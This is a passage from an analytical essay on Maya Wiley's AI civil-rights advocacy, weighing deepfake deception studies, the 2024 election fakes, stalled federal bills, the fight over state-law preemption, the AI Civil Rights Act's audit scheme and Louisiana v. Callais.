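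The published version had 3,035 participants: adults, teachers, school principals, middle school students and students at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants watched four videos of 10 to 15 seconds, each showing a different person known for their views on climate change. Each video was randomly selected to be either real or a deepfake in which the speaker took the opposite view. Participants then judged whether it was real.

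Depending on the group, people failed to identify the video correctly in 27 to 50 percent of answers. This is close to Wiley's range, but it includes answers that called real videos fake and answers from people who said they couldn't tell. Without the "couldn't tell" answers, 11 to 33 percent were wrong. Her upper figure therefore overstates how many people mistook a fake for a real video. Still, only 46 percent of US adults' answers about deepfakes were correct.

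Wiley was less accurate when she said that seeing a deepfake repeatedly, from different sources, can deepen belief in it. Doss and colleagues never showed anyone the same message twice. They found that teachers, principals and both groups of students became worse at spotting deepfakes by the third and fourth videos, but found no such effect in the sample of US adults, the group most like the electorate.

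Cohn relied on a different experiment, later published in the *Journal of Politics* as *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025). The researchers invented scandals about Senator Warren and placed them in a simulated Facebook feed. In a national sample of 5,724 people tested in 2020, the fake video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, fake audio 44 percent and fake text 42 percent (Washington University in St. Louis, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*).

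Cohn was right that deepfakes were no more credible than other fakes. But over 40 percent is a high rate of deception, and the experiment couldn't test Wiley's claim about volume, because the researchers decided how many fakes people saw. They also needed industry partners and a professional actor to make their videos. Someone with a laptop can now make similar ones, which was the change she was warning about. The result for text shows a limitation of the bills she backed, since neither would have covered a made-up headline.

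Cohn also told the committee that digital literacy and political knowledge "uniformly" helped people recognize deepfakes, and offered education as an alternative to a ban. The evidence is more mixed. In the simulated feed, people who knew more about politics were no better at detecting the fakes. They did better in a second test, when the researchers asked them to look for fakes, but still judged only about five of eight videos correctly. Barari and colleagues found that warnings and information only sometimes reduced the effects, and then only somewhat.

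His other remedy, answering false speech with true speech, has a similar weakness. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which viewers of fake videos of Nancy Pelosi and a Dutch politician correctly suspected that they were fake but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. A correction can therefore convince people that a video is fake without repairing their opinion of the person in it.

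The Warren researchers' most useful finding for Wiley is that people often dismissed real videos as fake when the footage embarrassed their own party. Shown a real recording of Obama talking privately with Russia's president, 50 percent of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 20 percent of Democrats. Simon had warned the committee about this "liar's dividend," in which people use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to reject true evidence. This effect fits Wiley's emphasis on trust better than her figures on deception do.

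The fakes in both experiments are old by 2026 standards. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* reports that people can no longer reliably tell authentic images, audio and video from those made with publicly available tools. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University test in which 632 people watched a real or synthetic video about a fictional ballot initiative. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the two kinds changed people's votes. A synthetic video that persuades as well as a real one doesn't make a lie more convincing, but it can be made without filming anything.

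### The 2024 election and the 2026 midterms

Wiley had written that old false stories would certainly return in 2024 "with even more intensity," and that AI could "turbocharge" their volume and spread. In January 2024, 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a robocall in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice encouraged them to skip the state's primary. The consultant behind it faced criminal charges and a large fine, according to *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article. The robocall was an example of an AI fake meant to stop people from voting, which her testimony had lacked. But New Hampshire is one of the whitest states, so the case does not support her prediction that voters of color would bear more of the harm.

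Other fakes that year showed Biden in military fatigues or Black voters embracing Trump, and fact-checkers debunked both. The fakes of Black voters came closer to her prediction, although they seem meant to win Black votes rather than suppress them. Trump also falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally were fake, an example of the liar's dividend.

Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed 78 political deepfakes and were skeptical that AI was the main problem, because people can produce similar deceptions cheaply without it. This supports Chilson's view. The 2024 cases show that Wiley foresaw the kinds of fakes that would appear, but not that AI greatly increased the total amount of disinformation, let alone changed the result.

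Chatbots can also give voters false information when nobody intends to deceive, and neither of the bills Wiley endorsed would have dealt with such errors. Klobuchar told the hearing that she had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it had sent voters to 1234 Elm Street, which doesn't exist. In a letter from the Office of Representative Lawler (2026), lawmakers asked four federal agencies to protect the midterms from AI risks. They cited research after the 2024 election in which leading AI models routinely gave inaccurate or incomplete answers to voters' basic questions. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. The letter dates from July, four months before the midterms, so it shows what worried lawmakers but not what happened to voters in November.

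### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed neither bill. The Rules Committee approved the ban on deceptive AI media on May 15, 2024, but Bill Sponsor lists no Senate vote on it. That July, Klobuchar sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, to pass the ban and a newer bill on labeling AI in political ads. Both attempts failed. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology Applauds Klobuchar Efforts* (2024), K.J. Bagchi, then the Center's vice president, responded rather than Wiley. He called disinformation "voter suppression in sheep's clothing" and said the bills were "by no means dead." In September, six weeks before the election, Klobuchar again urged Republicans to act (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

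The bills expired when that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced the ban on March 31, 2025, and sent it to the Rules Committee, where it remained as of June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* also lists a House version, H.R. 5272.

AGORA's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) classifies the original labeling bill as defunct. House members introduced a similar one, the U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), on July 23, 2026. It would require a statement in political ads that contain images, video or audio made with generative AI. The 2023 bill covered only images and video, so the new one would do more about fake voices like the one in the Iowa ad that Wiley described to the Senate.

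## 2024 to 2026: federal law, state laws and voting rights

At the end of 2024, Wiley still hoped that Congress would pass a bipartisan AI law. A year later, she was trying to stop President Trump from blocking the AI laws that states had passed instead. In May 2026, she opened the Center's annual technology meeting by talking about a Supreme Court decision on voting districts.

### The House task force report

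A bipartisan House task force published its report on AI on December 17, 2024. Wiley, who had spoken to the task force, responded for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in its *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024). She said people "on both sides of the aisle" understood the harms, and she praised the report's attention to privacy and job training. She also wanted regular testing, a ban on biased AI, and ways to identify deepfakes that undermine the right to vote.

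She hoped the recommendations would shape legislation in the next session. Her tone was friendly and bipartisan, although she thanked only two politicians by name, both Democrats: Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, and Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the task force.

### Civil rights enforcement in 2025

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump reversed several equal opportunity orders and began pressing companies and schools to drop their diversity practices. Wiley responded in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division* (2025). She credited the civil rights movement with principles that Americans had embraced since the 1960s.

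Trump's order of April 23 mattered more for AI. It declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights responded in detail in a legal paper, *Trump's Executive Order*, rather than in a statement by Wiley. According to the paper, agencies had already taken down guidance on AI in hiring and tenant screening. On December 10 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately and without asking for public comment.

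Wiley had named Title VI in July 2023 as a law that the government should enforce. But the Supreme Court has held that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private citizens can't sue under the disparate-impact regulations, which only the federal government could enforce. A police department that takes Justice Department grants and uses a biased program without intending to discriminate therefore faces much less legal risk.

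Trump argued in his order that disparate impact "all but requires" businesses to engage in "racial balancing," according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). The coalition replies in its paper that a plaintiff must show a substantial disparity, that employers can justify their practices, and that Title VII explicitly bans quotas.

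That is correct as a description of the law, but an employer worried about being sued may not wait to test it in court. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidates had scored high enough to be promoted and the city feared a lawsuit. A group of firefighters sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who passed. So the pressure that Trump's order described is real, but employers who give in to it without good evidence that the test was unlawful are already breaking the law.

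### The fight over state laws

As federal agencies retreated, state laws became more important. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems. The ban would have preempted, or overridden, those laws without creating federal AI rules to replace them.

Staff and member organizations led the coalition's opposition. In a letter signed by Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, then its senior director, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) called the ban a "get out of jail free card" for corporations. In June, more than 50 organizations signed a letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*. By then, the Senate version would have made states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband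 money, which put two of Wiley's long-standing causes in conflict.

The organizations warned that the ban could block laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that set testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. It could also block laws in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico that require political ads to disclose their use of AI. Those states had already done roughly what Wiley asked Congress to do in 2023. The organizations also feared that the ban could affect ordinary civil rights and consumer laws, because the term "automated decision systems" could describe almost any computer program.

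On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The ban's supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a letter opposing it from 36 attorneys general of both parties, and in December Congress dropped the provision.

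Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome or ideologically biased, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened their federal funding. VanDruff and Gorecki, in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, note that the order singles out Colorado's AI law but does not itself preempt any state law.

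Wiley responded the same day, after the coalition held a press briefing with the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* (2025), she said "this regime" cared more about "the tech CEOs funding a gilded ballroom" than about the public. She recalled the 99–1 vote and predicted that the order would fail in court. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States* includes a shorter version of her remarks, which leaves out the word "regime" and the reference to the ballroom.

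In both versions she said she could never support a ban on local protections while there were "no federal safeguards to speak of." This overstates the problem, as federal statutes still prohibit disparate impact in employment and housing and private citizens can sue, which the coalition's own legal paper points out. But federal law imposes no general duty to test software before companies use it on people, and federal agencies are no longer eager to bring disparate impact cases.

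Her prediction about the courts has some support. The coalition's paper cites the law firm Gibson Dunn, which thought the Justice Department's preemption arguments were unlikely to succeed. But an administration can discourage state laws without winning a case. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

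### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule point first to the number of state laws. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI-related measures, according to MeriTalk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI was among the companies pressing for national standards. Senator Ted Cruz argued that separate state rules would slow the market's growth. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that the United States could not compete with China while a "patchwork of conflicting state regulations" restricted its companies.

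The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws duplicate one another. Suppose a company with $2 million in annual revenue sells hiring software in ten states, and an audit costs $50,000. If every state requires its own audit, the company pays $500,000, a quarter of its revenue. A good national standard could reduce that to $50,000 by having all ten states accept one thorough audit. The ten-year ban would have saved the company even more, but only because states could not have required audits at all.

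Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Government Executive (2025) that the race with China was no reason to "abandon the principles of America." That statement of values doesn't answer Castro's claim about cost. A better answer is that testing a tenant-screening program for bias has little effect on who builds the most advanced AI. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which employers also use to screen applicants.

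Others say existing law is enough. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) found it short on details. *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (Kaletka, 2026) argues that preemption would shift accountability to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), industry-specific regulators and private lawsuits. But Trump has told federal agencies to hold back on disparate-impact enforcement, which leaves private lawsuits, and a rejected applicant can't easily sue over software she doesn't know about.

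Some Republicans who dislike Wiley's politics also oppose preemption. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida rejected the ban partly on states' rights grounds, and Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, praised its removal, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Their reasons have little to do with algorithmic discrimination, so these Republicans may not support the federal law she wants.

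### The AI Civil Rights Act

Wiley endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act on December 2, 2025, when she joined Markey and several House Democrats as they reintroduced the bill. "Guess what innovation is not? Harmful," she said, according to GBH's *Unacceptable* (2025). She then described an algorithm rejecting a qualified applicant because a disability had given him a facial tic, and called this "discrimination even when it's a white man."

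In 2023 Wiley had talked mostly about gaps between races, income groups and sexes. Now she stressed that civil rights law "protects every single one of us," and said the administration refused to acknowledge it. The disability example makes that point well. Her remark about innovation is less helpful because it rules out the conflict by definition. A new program can help most applicants and still treat some unfairly.

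In a written statement on the AI Civil Rights Act, Wiley warned that AI could "supercharge bias" and called the bill a "strong pro-civil rights federal standard" (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee Joins Colleagues in Reintroducing AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). She also called AI a "paradigm shift" (TheGrio, *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others*, 2025).

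The text of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) covers software that makes or helps make important decisions about people in areas including employment, education, housing, health care, credit, insurance, policing, elections and public benefits. It places duties on developers, who build the software, and deployers, who use it commercially. The definitions make no exception for small companies.

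The bill would bar both groups from offering or using software in a way that causes disparate impact or otherwise discriminates. It names 15 protected characteristics, including income level and limited English proficiency. A company could justify unequal results much as an employer can under Title VII.

In the earlier example, a résumé program passes 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. Under Title VII, an applicant usually has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. The bill would have courts treat the whole program as one practice unless the company proved that its parts could be separated. That would help applicants a great deal, since an outsider can rarely tell which of a program's many inputs caused the gap.

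An independent audit, a test by someone other than the company that makes or uses the system, would take place only if the company first found a risk:

1. Before release, the developer considers whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm. The deployer does the same for its own intended use.
2. A company that finds no plausible harm sends its reasons to the FTC. Otherwise it must hire an auditor, who examines the design, the data, the test results and the potential for disparate impact.
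3. Each year after release, the deployer looks for harm that has occurred. If it finds any, it hires an auditor again.
4. The developer receives a summary of the audit, and reviews each year whether the software performs in practice as it did in testing.
5. Companies send their full evaluations to the FTC and publish summaries.

This divides the work between developers and deployers, which Wiley had not done in 2023. The first step is the weak point, because a company can avoid hiring an auditor by not looking hard for harm. It would have to give the FTC its reasons for not hiring one, but this is a safeguard only if FTC staff read them. The company also pays its auditor, although the bill bars other financial ties between them.

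The bill offers a more limited right to reach a human being than the list of five protections Wiley gave the Senate. The FTC would decide when people could opt out of an automated decision, taking practicality into account. The bill also appears to leave out most deepfakes. Its section on elections covers matters such as voter rolls, polling places and redistricting, not false videos of candidates.

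The FTC, state attorneys general and private individuals could all enforce the law. An individual who won could receive the greater of three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, and a company could not use an arbitration clause to keep her out of court. Before suing, she would have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to say whether they would intervene. Under the present administration, private suits and state cases would probably matter more than the FTC.

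The 2024 version of the bill never left committee. The new Senate version, sponsored by five Democrats, was still in the Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan also listed the House version as awaiting action in committee. Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Objections to the Act

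The bill's supporters argue in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* that civil rights laws made housing and job markets fairer without destroying them, anticipating the objection that regulation kills innovation. But those laws mainly prohibited conduct, while the bill would also require evaluations, public disclosures and ten years of record-keeping. If a court counted each rejection as a violation, a program that unlawfully rejected 1,000 people could cost its owner $15 million. Individuals could also sue over the disclosure rules, so in principle someone could bring a case because a notice exceeded the bill's 500-word limit.

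Fixed damages serve a purpose because someone who lost a chance at an interview can seldom prove what it was worth, and few lawyers would take the case without a minimum award. Congress could keep fixed damages for private discrimination suits and leave paperwork violations to regulators.

A technical difficulty is that the bill sets no minimum size for a difference in results. Suppose an auditor checks a perfectly fair program for differences on all 15 characteristics, using tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

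1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

A fair program would then fail at least one test more than half the time. Auditors can handle this by setting a stricter threshold or repeating the test on new data, and the FTC could write these methods into its rules. Without them, companies might spend money explaining results that are due to chance.

Some companies say they already test for bias. The Lawyers' Committee replies that internal checks are not enough. Amazon's failed hiring program fits both positions because the company found the fault itself but the public learned about it from Reuters.

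The bill would not give companies a single national rule either. Whitford (2025) reported in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* that its sponsors intend it as a minimum standard that states can build on. States could then fix what Congress gets wrong, but a company might still need a separate audit for each state. Congress could reduce this duplication by requiring states to accept the federal audit while leaving them free to prohibit more than federal law does. Wiley's objection to preemption "while" federal safeguards are missing seems to leave room for this compromise. But at the Center's meeting in May 2026, Montoya-Boyer told Hendrix that states should keep the power to legislate even under a federal standard.

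The most serious threat to the Act is a constitutional challenge. In the New Haven case, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that laws against disparate impact make employers discriminate by requiring them to examine outcomes by race and act on what they find. The coalition responds in its legal paper that the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, relied on limits in the law, including the rule that a statistical gap alone is not enough to support a claim.

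The AI Civil Rights Act keeps that limit by allowing companies to justify their practices. But it covers more characteristics and makes it easier to challenge a whole system, so the 2015 decision offers the Act less protection than it offers the housing law. Kennedy has since retired, and in April 2026 the Court weakened a similar protection in voting law.

### *Louisiana v. Callais* and the May 2026 speech

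About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. A federal court found that the state's congressional map violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act by denying Black voters an equal chance to elect candidates of their choice, so the state drew a second majority-Black district. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, according to the Southern Coalition for Social Justice's *Supreme Court Deals Major Blow to Voting Rights Act in Louisiana Case* (2026).

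In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Leaders Respond to Supreme Court Decision in Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Wiley said that the majority had helped partisan politicians discriminate against voters of color. "This is not over," she added. She did not mention AI.

She made the connection on May 12, in her opening remarks at the Center's meeting. "So I'm angry," she said, though the decision had not surprised her. In the passages that Hendrix broadcast, she asked why she was starting with the decision at a technology conference. She answered that both subjects were ultimately about whether "the people get to decide the shape of society," and whether everyone has the opportunity to help shape it.

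She seems to think that people need political power to get protection from AI. If a district map weakens Black voters' influence, their representatives have less reason to care when software denies those voters a loan. This connects AI to the coalition's oldest work and builds on her 2023 argument that voting restrictions had damaged trust in elections. But unfair maps can't fully explain the lack of a federal AI law. Congress also failed to pass one before *Callais*, and the senators who voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state laws did not agree on an alternative.

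The Fair Elections Center's *By Weakening Section 2, Callais Opens the Door to Maps* recounts that Congress amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to prohibit discriminatory results even without proof of intent. Disparate impact law takes the same approach to hiring software. If plaintiffs have to prove intent, they will usually lose voting cases because legislators can keep their motives private, and hiring software cases because a program has no motives.

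The AI Civil Rights Act mentions redistricting but would do little about maps like Louisiana's. It regulates companies that develop software for governments, and deployers that act commercially. A legislature using such software to draw its own districts apparently would not count as a deployer.

Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who gave the keynote after Wiley's remarks, told Hendrix that even before the current decline, American democracy "often wasn't serving the vast majority of people anyway." Wiley, by contrast, had testified in 2023 that the Voting Rights Act built trust, which was then lost after 2010. If Benjamin is right, restoring the Act to full strength would still leave much of the problem unsolved.

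### The July 2026 letter

On July 16, 2026, the coalition and 29 other organizations wrote to a House Democratic commission on AI. Wiley's name is on the letterhead, but the signatories are organizations, so the letter is not her statement alone (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). One of the commission's three co-chairs was Ted Lieu, whom Wiley had thanked in 2024 for his work on the bipartisan task force. On the commission, he was working only with Democrats, who were then in the minority.

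The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asked for a law that would apply a disparate impact standard to developers and deployers, provide for independent audits and give individuals a right to sue. The organizations wanted no preemption language, a firmer position than Wiley's in December. They also gave more space to jobs than she had in 2023, and asked for money to retrain workers displaced by AI.

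Their account of bias is more precise than the one in her early interviews. One example is a hiring program that has representative data but counts applicants as "qualified" only if they resemble past hires, most of whom were white. More data of the same kind would not fix that program, just as it would not fix the hospital algorithm Wiley described in 2023.

The organizations also cited a poll by the Center and a research firm, in which 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that their AI does not discriminate in jobs, loans and housing. Support was strong in both parties. The organizations didn't say in the letter whether the pollsters mentioned any cost. No company can prove that a program never discriminates, so legislators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.
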